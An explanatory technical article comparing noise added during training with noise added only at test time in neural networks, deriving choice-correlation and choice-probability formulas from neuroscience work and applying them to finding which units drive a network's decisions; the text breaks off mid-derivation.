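# Noise during training versus noise added only at test time: how the timing changes which units appear to drive a neural network's decisions

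## Why add noise to a network that always gives the same answer?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, which is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and after that the weights usually stay the same. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same image produces the same activation in every unit and the same final scores every time.

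A network that always gives the same answer to the same input is convenient for most purposes, but it rules out one natural way of finding out which units a decision depends on, which is to correlate each unit's activity with the decision. If an experimenter runs the network a thousand times on the same input, neither the units' activity nor the decision varies, so the correlation between them is undefined. Changing the input does not really help, because the unit and the decision then both depend on the input. A unit that responds to whiskers will correlate with the answer "cat" across a set of photographs even if the output layer doesn't use it.

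Noise supplies variation that does not come from the input. The experimenter adds small random disturbances inside the network, runs the same input many times, and looks for units whose activity varies with the decision. Each run, with its own random draw of the noise, is called a trial. How far the result can be trusted may depend on whether the network was trained with the same noise or the noise was added only after training.

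Language models often give different answers to the same question because their output is sampled. The network computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate step then draws one at random according to those scores. Until the first draw, nothing inside the network varies between attempts. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) describes the problem this causes for COCONUT, a type of language model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal states instead of written words. Repeated attempts at one prompt followed identical internal paths, so a training method that compares the rewards of several attempts had nothing to compare. Jung therefore zeroed some units at random, with a fresh pattern for each attempt. This was done to improve training, not to find relevant units, but the lack of internal variation is an obstacle to both.

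### What neuroscientists measure in animals

Most cortical neurons respond differently from trial to trial, even when the stimulus is well controlled. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* raises the question of whether this variability affects behaviour or only reflects the limits of measurement.

In an influential 1996 study, *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues recorded single neurons in monkeys' area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. Some fraction of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the monkey then reported the direction with an eye movement. When the common motion was weak or absent, the monkeys gave both answers to the same stimulus, so the researchers could sort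 the trials by answer and compare the neuron's firing between the two groups.

Britten and colleagues called their measure choice probability, the chance that an observer who sees one unit's activity on two trials with different choices can tell which is which. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect association. One unusual neuron, shown in detail, had values of 0.57, 0.78 and 0.75 for three stimuli near the monkey's threshold. The average across 299 neurons was near 0.55, which corresponds to about 7 per cent more firing on trials when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the neurons differed significantly from chance when tested alone, though most of those differed in the expected direction. Because the link was weak in any single cell but common across the population, they concluded that the monkeys probably pooled signals from many neurons.

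Later work has broadly supported the measurement. *Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026, preprint) pooled 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies. More sensitive neurons had higher choice probabilities, and after controlling for sensitivity, the values were consistent across most tasks and brain regions. They were lower in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and higher for stimuli that observers can perceive in two ways.

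The meaning of choice probability is less settled. A high value may arise because the neuron helps to cause the choice, as researchers often infer, but it can also arise because the forming decision influences the neuron, as Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) point out in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*. The meta-analysis gives the second explanation some support. It found that choice probability depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which Pletenev and colleagues take as evidence against models in which signals only travel forward. Neurons also share some of their noise, so a neuron that contributes nothing to the choice can vary together with one that does. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* therefore treats decision-related firing as circumstantial evidence, which only makes a neuron a candidate for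 contributing to the choice.

Artificial networks seem better suited to the measurement. An experimenter can record every unit at once and knows every weight. A single batch of trials yields a value for every unit, whereas ablation (removing a unit, usually by fixing its activity at zero or at its average) takes a separate run for each one. In a network without feedback connections, the decision also cannot affect the unit within a single pass, which rules out the top-down explanation, though shared noise remains a problem.

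The monkey's neurons were presumably noisy the whole time it was learning the task. In an artificial network, the experimenter chooses the noise and can add it to a network that was trained without it. *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* proposed using noise to find the units that matter as early as 2004. Its method was to stimulate each unit in turn with a random current and measure how far the rate of correct responses fell. According to its analysis, a steady current misidentifies the relevant units in some circuits, while a random current gives the right estimate however the units are connected.

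### The decision variable

Correlating a unit's activity with the decision variable, the continuous quantity whose sign or size settles the output, is more informative than correlating it with a choice between two answers. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) models an animal's choice as depending on whether the decision variable is above or below a threshold. Researchers can usually read this variable directly from an artificial network, whereas in an animal it is a hypothesis about the brain.

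An image classifier might give a photograph a score of 7.1 for "cat" and 6.4 for "dog", with much lower scores for every other label. The decision variable is the difference, 0.7, and the answer is "cat" as long as that difference stays above zero. Noise that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference, so it doesn't affect the decision.

The same construction works for a language model. Given the text "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed the bag to", we can subtract the model's raw score, or logit, for "John" as the next word from its logit for "Mary". This logit difference is a common measure of the effect of interventions inside language models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), for instance, used it in a task with a repeated name and a fixed set of 200 prompts. The experiment replaced the network's internal state at the second mention of the name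 with the state from a control prompt that had a different name there, and measured how much the logit difference changed. That disturbance was chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random, but a noise experiment needs the same output quantity.

Choice correlation is the correlation between a unit's activity and the decision variable across trials with the same input. It ranges from −1 to 1. Choice correlation and choice probability both measure unit–behaviour covariation, the tendency of a unit's activity and the decision to vary together across such trials.

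For artificial networks, choice correlation is often more practical than choice probability. If noise moves the cat–dog difference between 0.5 and 0.9, the answer is always "cat", and choice probability cannot be computed without trials of the other choice. Britten and colleagues required at least three correct and three incorrect decisions before they calculated it for a stimulus. Choice correlation is still well defined because the difference varies. However, it does not measure the size of that variation. A unit can follow the decision variable almost perfectly while the variable hardly moves, so a high correlation does not show that the unit could ever change an answer.

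### Kinds of noise

The simplest kind is additive Gaussian noise. On each trial the experimenter draws a separate random number for each unit from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the unit's activation. If the curve has the same width for every unit, they all receive noise of the same typical size, including units that are silent on that input.

Dropout sets each unit to zero at random with a fixed probability *p*, the dropout rate, and rescales the rest. A unit with activation *a* becomes 0 with probability *p* and *a*/(1 − *p*) otherwise. Its average is (1 − *p*) × *a*/(1 − *p*) = *a*, the value without noise, and its variance is *a*² × *p*/(1 − *p*). At a dropout rate of 0.1 the standard deviation is a third of the activation, and at 0.5 it equals the activation. So dropout disturbs strongly active units most, and a unit at zero stays at zero unless noise from earlier layers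 moves it. Gaussian noise and dropout can therefore give quite different results for the same network on the same input.

In the original 2012 version of dropout, the rescaling came after training, when the finished network multiplied its activations by 1 − *p* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Standard software libraries now divide by 1 − *p* during training instead. Someone who switches dropout back on in a finished network has to know which convention it followed, or every activation will be off by a constant factor.

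Even correct rescaling preserves only the unit's own average activation. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide activations by a measure of their overall spread or size. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) analyses dropout placed before such a layer, its usual position in language models. Unless the activations entering the layer average zero, dropout shrinks the average signal that reaches the next set of weights.

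Noise can also act on the weights, as in DropConnect, a relative of dropout that sets individual weights to zero at random. Changing a weight affects the receiving unit in proportion to the activity arriving along that connection, so the same random change can matter on one input and have no effect on another.

### The four regimes

A network can be trained with or without noise and then tested with or without it, which gives four combinations. Testing here means any run of the finished network.

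| Noise in training | Noise at test | Common practice | Do units vary on a fixed input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Language model pretrained without dropout, run as usual | No |
| Yes | No | Standard dropout | No |
| No | Yes | Gaussian noise added to a finished language model | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Monte Carlo dropout; DropConnect | Yes |

Standard dropout belongs in the second row because its purpose is to improve training. It discourages units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, and it reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. After training, the developers switch dropout off and use the whole network. The noise has affected the weights, but the activations are as repeatable as those of a network trained without noise.

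Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly zeroing units at test time. The user runs the same input many times and uses the spread of the outputs to measure the network's uncertainty. These repeated runs also provide the trials that a choice correlation requires, although the method was not designed to find relevant units. DropConnect is in the same row because its standard form also draws random values at test time, as Labach and colleagues explain.

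The third row is test-only noise, which is added to a finished network that was trained without it. It should be compared with matched noise, which is of the same kind, size and place in training and at test. The fourth row also includes some noise that isn't matched. For example, a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and tested at 0.5 had noise both times, but its weights were not trained with the larger disturbances used at test.

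### Where today's language models fall

Most earlier language models were trained with dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists a rate of 0.1 for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three widely studied models from 2018 to 2020. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3 and OPT kept the inherited settings, Google's PaLM used dropout only in fine-tuning (the shorter training that follows pretraining, the main run), and models in the style of Meta's LLaMA no longer explicitly document its use. Elhoushi and colleagues conclude that dropout has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models, and Jung also says modern practice has mostly abandoned it. The usual explanation is that a model that passes only once over an enormous body of text has little opportunity to overfit. Experiments discussed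 in a later section also found that dropout made such models worse.

This evidence supports a general statement but not a claim about every recent model. It consists mainly of researchers' accounts of the field in 2025 and 2026, and partly of model reports that don't mention dropout, which doesn't establish that the rate was zero. There are also exceptions. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a dropout rate of 0.1 for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that its researchers trained from scratch. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used noise to improve models that must train repeatedly on scarce text, by adding randomly masked copies of the text alongside the clean text. Elhoushi and colleagues themselves argue for bringing back a form of dropout that skips entire layers.

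Developers may use dropout in fine-tuning even if they left it out of pretraining, so an experimenter has to check a particular model's training history to know whether it was trained with noise. Without that information, it is reasonable to assume that a current large language model was trained without internal noise, and that any noise an experimenter adds to its activations is present only at test time.

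## What does a correlation between a noisy unit and the decision measure?

A unit's choice correlation depends on how strongly the decision variable responds to the unit, how noisy the unit is, and which other units share its noise. The same formula combines these factors for both matched noise and test-only noise, because it involves only the trained network and the noise present at test. Training affects the result by setting the weights used in the formula.

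### The formula for a linear readout

The simplest case is a layer of noisy units whose weighted sum is the decision variable, d. If rₖ is the activity of unit k on one trial and wₖ is its readout weight, then d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. The last layer of an image classifier works like this. A unit's readout weight for "cat" against "dog" is its weight towards the cat score minus its weight towards the dog score.

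The noise covariance, Σ, is a table with one row and one column per unit. The entry Σₖₖ is the variance of unit k across trials, σₖ², and the entry Σₖⱼ is the covariance between units k and j. Two quantities follow from it:

- The covariance between unit k and the decision variable is Σₖ₁w₁ + Σₖ₂w₂ + …, or (Σw)ₖ for short. It includes a term for every unit that shares noise with unit k.
- The variance of the decision variable is wᵀΣw, which adds up wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of units.

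A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / √(Σₖₖ · wᵀΣw)

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) derive the formula in this form for neurons in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. The formula uses only variances and covariances, so it doesn't require Gaussian noise and also holds for dropout.

If the units' noise is independent, only the unit's own term survives in the numerator:

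Cₖ = wₖσₖ / √(sum of wⱼ²σⱼ² over all units)

The correlation depends on both the unit's readout weight and the size of its noise. Take three units with readout weights 2, 1 and −1. If they are equally noisy, their choice correlations are 0.82, 0.41 and −0.41, in proportion to the weights. If the standard deviations of their noise are instead 0.5, 2 and 2, the correlations become 0.33, 0.67 and −0.67. The first unit now has the weakest correlation, although it still has the largest weight.

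Gaussian noise and dropout can rank the same units differently. Gaussian noise of equal size in every unit of the readout layer makes the correlation proportional to the unit's readout weight wₖ. Dropout makes the noise's standard deviation σₖ proportional to the unit's activation aₖ, so the correlation is proportional to wₖaₖ, the amount the unit adds to the decision variable on that input. A silent unit with a large readout weight therefore has a high choice correlation under Gaussian noise and none under dropout.

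With independent noise, the squared correlations of all the units add up to 1. If N units contribute equally, each has a correlation of 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred units and 0.01 for ten thousand. *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (Wohrer and Machens, 2013) describes the same pattern for choice probability, which is very large for a neuron that determines the percept alone and low for each of several independent contributors.

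Shared noise can raise choice correlations considerably. Suppose the N units have equal weights and equal variances, and every pair has a noise correlation of c. The formula then gives C = √(c + (1 − c)/N). For ten thousand units, a pairwise correlation of just 0.01 raises each unit's choice correlation from 0.01 to 0.10. Adding more units hardly lowers it, because the shared part of the noise doesn't average out. Shared noise can also give a choice correlation to a unit whose readout weight is zero.

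Neuroscientists had argued over whether choice probabilities mostly reflected correlated noise and so carried little information about the readout. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* says that a 2013 study by Haefner and colleagues may have reconciled the two sides by showing mathematically that both the noise and the readout matter. That study, *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, also showed how to infer the readout weights. In the linear case, this means multiplying the covariances between the units and the decision variable by the inverse of Σ, which is the same as regressing the decision variable on all the units at once. The regression separates a unit's own effect from noise it shares with others, provided that no unit's noise is an exact combination of the rest.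 In an artificial network, the main burden is running enough trials.

### When the readout is optimal for the noise

The formula becomes much simpler if the readout weights are the best possible ones for the noise. Suppose the task is to judge small differences between images on a scale from a dog (0) to a cat (100). A unit's signal slope, fₖ′, is how much its average activity changes for each step along that scale. The linear readout with the smallest error has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, which favour units with steep slopes and low noise and take account of the noise that units share. When these weights go into the formula, Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel in the numerator, leaving

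Cₖ = (fₖ′/σₖ) / √(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′) = ϑ/ϑₖ

Here ϑₖ = σₖ/fₖ′ is the unit's threshold, the change in the input that shifts its average activity by one standard deviation of its noise. The behavioural threshold, ϑ, is the corresponding change for the whole readout. If a unit has a threshold of 40 points on the dog–cat scale and the whole network has a threshold of 4, the unit's choice correlation should be 0.1.

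Under an optimal readout, the formula for a unit's choice correlation no longer contains the readout weight. The correlation measures how informative the unit is about the input compared with the whole population. Two units with the same slope and the same amount of noise have equal correlations, even if their weights differ because one of them shares more noise with its neighbours.

An experimenter can also test for the optimal case without knowing Σ, by measuring both thresholds and checking whether their ratio matches the choice correlation. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues did this for two brain areas, MSTd and VIP, in monkeys that judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. Choice correlations were close to the optimal prediction in MSTd but two to three times the prediction in VIP. Yet inactivating MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgements, while inactivating VIP did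 not.

Two explanations fitted these data. In one, the monkeys' brains gave VIP too much weight, and noise in the two areas was nearly independent. In the other, VIP had very little weight, and its neurons correlated with the choice mainly through noise shared with MSTd. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second much more likely, because the first would mean that the brain discards almost all the information available to it. Inferring the weights from the choice correlations therefore required assumptions about the noise.

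An artificial network trained without noise can fail this test for a simpler reason. Optimal weights depend on the noise covariance Σ, and training without noise could not adapt the weights to it. If an experimenter adds noise later, there is no general reason to expect Cₖ = ϑ/ϑₖ.

### Converting to choice probability

If the unit's activity and the decision variable follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the two answers are equally common, a choice correlation of C corresponds to a choice probability of

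CP = 1/2 + (2/π) · arctan(C / √(2 − C²))

The derivation compares two independent trials, the first with the decision variable above the threshold and the second with it below. The chance that the unit is more active on the first trial is the probability that three Gaussian quantities are all positive, divided by 1/4, the chance that the two trials fall on those sides of the threshold. A standard formula for such probabilities shows that this ratio equals 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(C/√2), which is the same expression in another form.

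The formula agrees with the 2013 result of Haefner and colleagues. Chicharro and colleagues derived a more general conversion that allows one choice to be more frequent than the other, and showed that it reduces to the 2013 result, an arctangent, when the choices are equally frequent. For weak correlations, the arctangent is close to the straight line CP ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) · C, which *A note on choice and detect probabilities* (Haefner, 2015) uses for balanced choices. At C = 0.1 both give 0.545, and at C = 0.5 the arctangent gives 0.730 and the line gives 0.725. They differ clearly only near C = 1, where the exact value is 1 and the line gives 0.95.

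Britten and colleagues found an average choice probability of 0.55 in area MT, which corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11. That value could come from about 80 independent neurons with equal influence, or from any very large pool in which each pair of neurons has a noise correlation of about 0.012, and the choice correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

Two of the assumptions often fail in artificial networks. The first is that the two answers are equally common, but noise might flip a classifier's answer on only one trial in ten. Haefner gives a correction for this. If one answer occurs on 90 per cent of trials, choice probability is about 22 per cent further from 0.5 than in the balanced case, although the choice correlation is unchanged. The second is that the distribution is Gaussian. A unit that dropout acts on directly has only two possible values when nothing else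 disturbs it, so the conversion does not apply.

### Deep networks and small noise

A unit in the middle of a deep network affects the decision through many further layers, so no single weight connects it to the decision variable. For small noise, the gradient can take the place of that weight. The gradient gₖ is the rate at which the decision variable changes when the activity of unit k changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays the same. If noise moves the units of the layer by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the decision variable moves by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. This is again a weighted sum, so

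Cₖ ≈ (Σg)ₖ / √(Σₖₖ · gᵀΣg)

Standard software computes the gradient for every unit in a single backward pass, as in training. Σ now describes all the noise in the layer, including noise from earlier layers. If noise also enters after the layer, it adds variance to the decision variable beyond gᵀΣg and lowers the correlation of every unit in the layer. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* treats "decision noise" in animals similarly, as a random term added to the weighted sum just before the choice.

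Unlike a weight, the gradient depends on the input. The same unit can have a large gradient on one photograph and a gradient of zero on another, because a later unit is active only on the first. A choice correlation measured on one input is therefore weak evidence about the unit's role on others.

How small the noise has to be depends on the network. Suppose a unit can affect the decision only through a rectifier, a later unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Without noise, the rectifier's input is −1, so its output and the gradient are both zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the rectifier's input will practically never switch it on. With the same weights and image but a standard deviation of 2, the rectifier is active on about 31 per cent of trials, and its output has a correlation of about 0.75 with the noisy unit.

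For Gaussian noise of any size, the average gradient over the noisy trials replaces the weight in the covariance, by Stein's lemma. In the example, that average is 0.31 instead of zero. With large noise, the covariance therefore measures the network's sensitivity around the disturbed activations, which may differ from its sensitivity around the activations the input normally produces.

A unit can also influence the decision without being correlated with it. If the decision variable depends on the square of the unit's fluctuation, equal increases and decreases have the same effect, so the choice correlation is zero. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends the theory to nonlinear cases like this one.

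### A chain of noisy units

Comparing units at different depths, rather than within one layer, raises another problem. Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov explored it in *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* using a simple chain of units. Each unit adds independent noise to the activity of the unit before it and passes on the total. The answer is 1 if the final total is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is zero, so noise alone determines the answer.

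Koulakov and colleagues first consider an example in which only one unit is noisy. The units before it never vary, while every unit after it carries the same fluctuation and so correlates perfectly with the final total. Koulakov and colleagues call the noisy unit the decision maker, because the answer depends on what happens there and the later units only relay it. They acknowledge that this is paradoxical, since the least reliable unit gets full credit for the decision.

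In the second example, every unit has the same amount of noise. The final total is the plain sum of all the noise terms, so each unit contributes equally. The correlations still differ widely, because the activity of the nth unit in a chain of N contains the first n noise terms. Its correlation with the final total is √(n/N), which in a chain of eleven rises from 0.30 at the first unit to 1 at the last.

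The third example multiplies the signal by a large factor K between units 5 and 6. This also multiplies the noise from the first five units by K. Variance scales with the square of the noise's size, so each of these units contributes K² times as much variance to the final total as each later unit. Because K is squared, its sign does not matter, and a negative link transmits as much noise as an equally strong positive one.

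The table shows the three examples for a chain of eleven units with K = 3. "Share" is the percentage of the final total's variance that comes from the unit's own noise.

| Unit | Noise in unit 5 only: correlation | Share | Equal noise: correlation | Share | Equal noise and strong link: correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined | 0% | 0.30 | 9% | 0.42 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.67 | 9% | 0.94 | 18% |
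| 6 | 1 | 0% | 0.74 | 9% | 0.95 | 2% |
| 11 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 9% | 1 | 2% |

With the strong link, unit 6 has a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome but adds only 2 per cent of the outcome's variance. Late units correlate best with the decision because their activity already contains almost all the noise that will affect the decision. Koulakov and colleagues compare these units to finger muscles, which correlate perfectly with what a person types but do not determine its content.

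If noise enters at every depth and each layer receives input only from the one before, a later layer's activity, taken as a whole, always predicts the decision variable at least as well as an earlier layer's. An individual unit in a late layer may still have a low correlation with the decision variable, because most artificial networks have many units in each layer.

### Two definitions of a decision maker

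Koulakov and colleagues drew two definitions from these examples. The first defines a unit's contribution as the increase, from the previous unit to that unit, in the squared correlation between a unit's activity and the final total. They derived the squared correlation by rescaling mutual information, which measures in bits how much a unit's activity reveals about the answer, so that units with equal noise would get equal credit. In the equal-noise chain, the squared correlation rises by 1/N at every step. The journal version, *How to find decision makers in neural networks* (2005), places decision making at "the points of emergence for behavioral correlations".

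Under the second definition, a unit's contribution is the variance of its own noise multiplied by the rate at which the output's variance grows with that noise variance. In a linear network this equals gₖ²σₖ², where σₖ² now covers only the noise that enters at unit k, not the noise it receives from other units. Dividing by the total over all units gives the unit's share.

Koulakov and colleagues prove that the two definitions give the same answer for any linear chain. The first definition requires an order in which to compare the units, and the researchers could extend it only to tree-shaped networks. The second also works in networks with loops or several paths. In one of their examples, a unit reaches the output along two paths of equal strength, which doubles its noise at the output, so it contributes four times as much variance as the others. If the two paths had opposite signs and their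 signals arrived together, the signals would cancel and the unit would contribute nothing.

The second definition suggests correlating the decision variable with the noise added to a unit instead of with the unit's total activity. The experimenter can do this because they generated the noise and can save every random draw. The resulting correlation leaves out everything the unit merely passed on. In a linear network with independent noise, its square equals the unit's share. In the chain with the strong link, the square would be 0.18 for unit 5 and 0.02 for unit 6, even though the two units' activities have almost the same correlation with the outcome.

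A source of variation may not deserve to be called a decision maker. Koulakov and colleagues admit that their definition is partly arbitrary. They defend it by arguing that apparent noise in a brain may be information from elsewhere, such as a memory or another sense, and that a noisy unit marks where this information enters. This argument does not apply to noise from a random number generator, which contains no information about the task. The experimenter also chooses the size of this noise in each unit, and doubling σₖ for one unit quadruples its gₖ²σₖ² without changing the network's weights.

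Koulakov and colleagues also give a "topological" version that avoids this dependence. It sets the noise variance to 1 in every unit, so that only the connections matter, and in a linear network it equals gₖ². Adding small, equal, independent noise to every unit of a deep network therefore only estimates the squared gradient, which a backward pass would give exactly without noise. A noise experiment can show more than this only if the noise is large enough to change the gradients.

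## What does a network learn when noise is present in training?

When noise is present in training, the network's error is the error it would make without noise plus the extra error the noise causes. Training reduces this total, so it favours weights that let little noise through to the output. We can calculate the size of this effect exactly for a linear readout, but only approximately for deep networks. For deep networks, the better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained networks with different amounts of noise and then removed units or edited the weights.

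### The penalty that noise adds

Take the linear readout d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and suppose that training should bring d close to a target t, such as an image's position on the dog–cat scale. On each training step, unit k has activity aₖ + εₖ. Here aₖ is its activity without noise, and εₖ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σₖ². The error on that step is

t − d = (t − w·a) − (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …)

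where w·a is short for w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …. Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. One is the squared error without noise. Another multiplies that error by the noise, and it averages to zero because the noise does. The last is the square of the total noise. If the noise in different units is independent, the products of different units' noise also average to zero, which leaves

average squared error = (t − w·a)² + sum of wₖ²σₖ²

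The sum is a penalty on the weights. A weight on a noisy unit adds more to the penalty than the same weight on a quiet one, and doubling a unit's noise quadruples the amount added. Training therefore moves weight away from noisy units when quieter units can supply the same signal. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) derived this penalty for autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder has many outputs, so the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights replaces wₖ².

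If the units share noise, the products of different units' noise no longer average to zero, and the penalty becomes wᵀΣw. This is the variance of the decision variable, the same quantity that appears in the formula for choice correlation.

### The weights at the minimum

To find the best weights, suppose that the images differ only slightly, so that each unit's average activity changes by fₖ′ (its signal slope) for every step along the dog–cat scale. When an image moves one step, the readout moves by w·f′, and it should also move by 1. If the training images have a variance of V along the scale, and the readout is correct for the middle image, the average squared error is

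V(1 − w·f′)² + wᵀΣw

The derivative with respect to the weights is zero when

Σw = V(1 − w·f′) f′

The factor V(1 − w·f′) is a single number, so the right-hand side is a multiple of f′. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ shows that the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′. The previous section called these weights optimal for the noise, and ordinary training with noise leads to them without anyone calculating Σ.

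For example, suppose units A and B both have a slope of 1 and independent noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives a perfect answer without noise, but with noise some pairs are much less accurate than others.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Squared error without noise | Squared error added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
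| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 45 |

The best pair of weights puts nine times as much weight on A as on B, because B's noise has nine times the variance. B keeps some weight because a weighted average of the two signals is less noisy than A alone. The penalty also shrinks both weights slightly, by about 0.9 per cent if the training images have a standard deviation of 10 points along the scale.

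Shared noise can give weight to a unit that carries no signal. Suppose unit A has a slope of 1, unit B has a slope of zero, both have a noise variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. The readout weights, Σ⁻¹f′, are then proportional to (1, −0.5). Because their noise is correlated, subtracting half of B's activity cancels part of the noise in A and reduces the noise variance at the output from 1 to 0.75. In a network without noise, this connection from B would serve no purpose.

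### Training without noise leaves the weights open

Without noise, the error reduces to V(1 − w·f′)². It is zero whenever w·f′ = 1, which fixes the units' total contribution but not how much each unit contributes. With a thousand units, the weights can vary in 999 independent directions without changing the error.

The starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) then settle the division. In plain gradient descent, every update is a multiple of f′, so the weights finish at

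w = w₀ + f′ (1 − w₀·f′) / (f′·f′)

where w₀ is the set of starting weights. If A and B both have a slope of 1 and start at zero, they finish at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.8 and −0.4, they finish at 1.1 and −0.1. The starting difference of 1.2 never disappears, because it has no effect on the error.

The optimiser affects the final weights even when the starting weights are the same. If the slopes are 2 and 1 and both weights start at zero, gradient descent finishes at 0.4 and 0.2. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's updates by their recent size, so both weights grow at the same rate and finish at about 0.33. Both readouts give the right answer for every image in this small range, but they depend on the two units in different proportions.

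Many developers also use weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights and can have exactly the same effect as noise. If every unit has independent noise of variance σ², the noise penalty is σ² × (sum of wₖ²). Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, call it a well-known result that linear regression with such noise is equivalent to ridge regression, the statistical name for this penalty. For a linear readout of fixed activations, a network trained without noise but with the right amount of weight decay therefore has the same weights as one trained with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every unit. The two methods give different results when the noise differs between units or depends on the input, and when the earlier layers are also learning.

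### Dropout's penalty depends on activity

Since dropout at rate p gives unit k a noise variance of aₖ² × p/(1 − p), its penalty for squared error and a linear readout is

p/(1 − p) × sum of wₖ²aₖ², averaged over the training inputs

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 1 at a rate of 0.5 and 9 at a rate of 0.9. Dropout penalises wₖaₖ, the unit's contribution to the decision variable, instead of the weight alone. A unit that is silent on an input therefore adds nothing to the penalty for that input, however large its weight. The penalty is large for a unit that is always highly active, even if its activity hardly changes between images. If two units have the same slope but average activations of about 10 and 100, the second receives roughly a hundredth of the first one's weight.

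The penalty is also smaller when a contribution is spread over many units. If one unit contributes c, the noise it causes has a variance of c² × p/(1 − p). If ten units contribute c/10 each, the total variance is a tenth of that. The output without noise is the same in both cases, so training without dropout creates no comparable pressure to use ten units instead of one.

Classifiers usually minimise a different error, the negative logarithm of the probability that they give to the correct answer. For two possible answers and a decision variable d, the probability of the first answer is q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The error is log(1 + eᵈ) − d if the first answer is correct, and log(1 + eᵈ) if the second is. Noise with an average of zero doesn't change the average of d, but it raises the average of log(1 + eᵈ), because that curve bends upwards. The increase is approximately

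½ × q(1 − q) × (variance of d caused by the noise)

This expression contains no label, so the penalty is the same whichever answer is correct, but it varies with confidence. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 per cent, so for the same noise the penalty is about 25 times smaller in the second case. Wager and colleagues checked the approximation for Gaussian disturbances and found it generally very accurate, although it overestimates the penalty near 50 per cent and underestimates it for very confident predictions.

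In such a classifier, dropout allows a large weight on a unit that is rarely active if the network's predictions are confident whenever it is active. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active only 4 per cent of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. After training on 75 examples, dropout had an accuracy of 73 per cent on test examples with an active useful feature, compared with 66 per cent for a penalty on the squared weights. Over all test examples, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. The two methods therefore weighted the same features differently, even though both discourage large weights.

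### The activations change too

So far the units' activations have been fixed, but training normally changes the layers that produce them. With Gaussian noise of a fixed size, a network can reduce the penalty by making its activations larger. If a unit's activation doubles and its outgoing weight halves, the signal at the output stays the same but the noise variance there falls to a quarter. Weight decay and normalisation layers limit this growth. Larger activations don't help against dropout, because dropout noise grows in proportion to the activation.

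Other kinds of noise lead to other patterns of activation. Poole and colleagues consider Gaussian noise whose variance equals the activation, roughly as in cortical neurons. The resulting penalty is the sum, over all units, of the unit's activation multiplied by its squared outgoing weights, which pushes many activations towards zero.

To see what individual units learned, they also trained autoencoders with 250 hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, varying both the noise on the input and the dropout in the hidden layer. Without either, the units tended not to pick up any interesting structure in the digits. More input noise made units respond to larger local patterns, and more dropout made them respond to long strokes or whole segments of a digit. The training noise changed what the units responded to, as well as how much weight the next layer gave them.

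### Small noise and the gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with noise on the input. Suppose a network produces the output y(x), and each input value receives independent noise with a small variance η². Expanding y in powers of the noise and averaging the squared error gives two additional terms of order η²:

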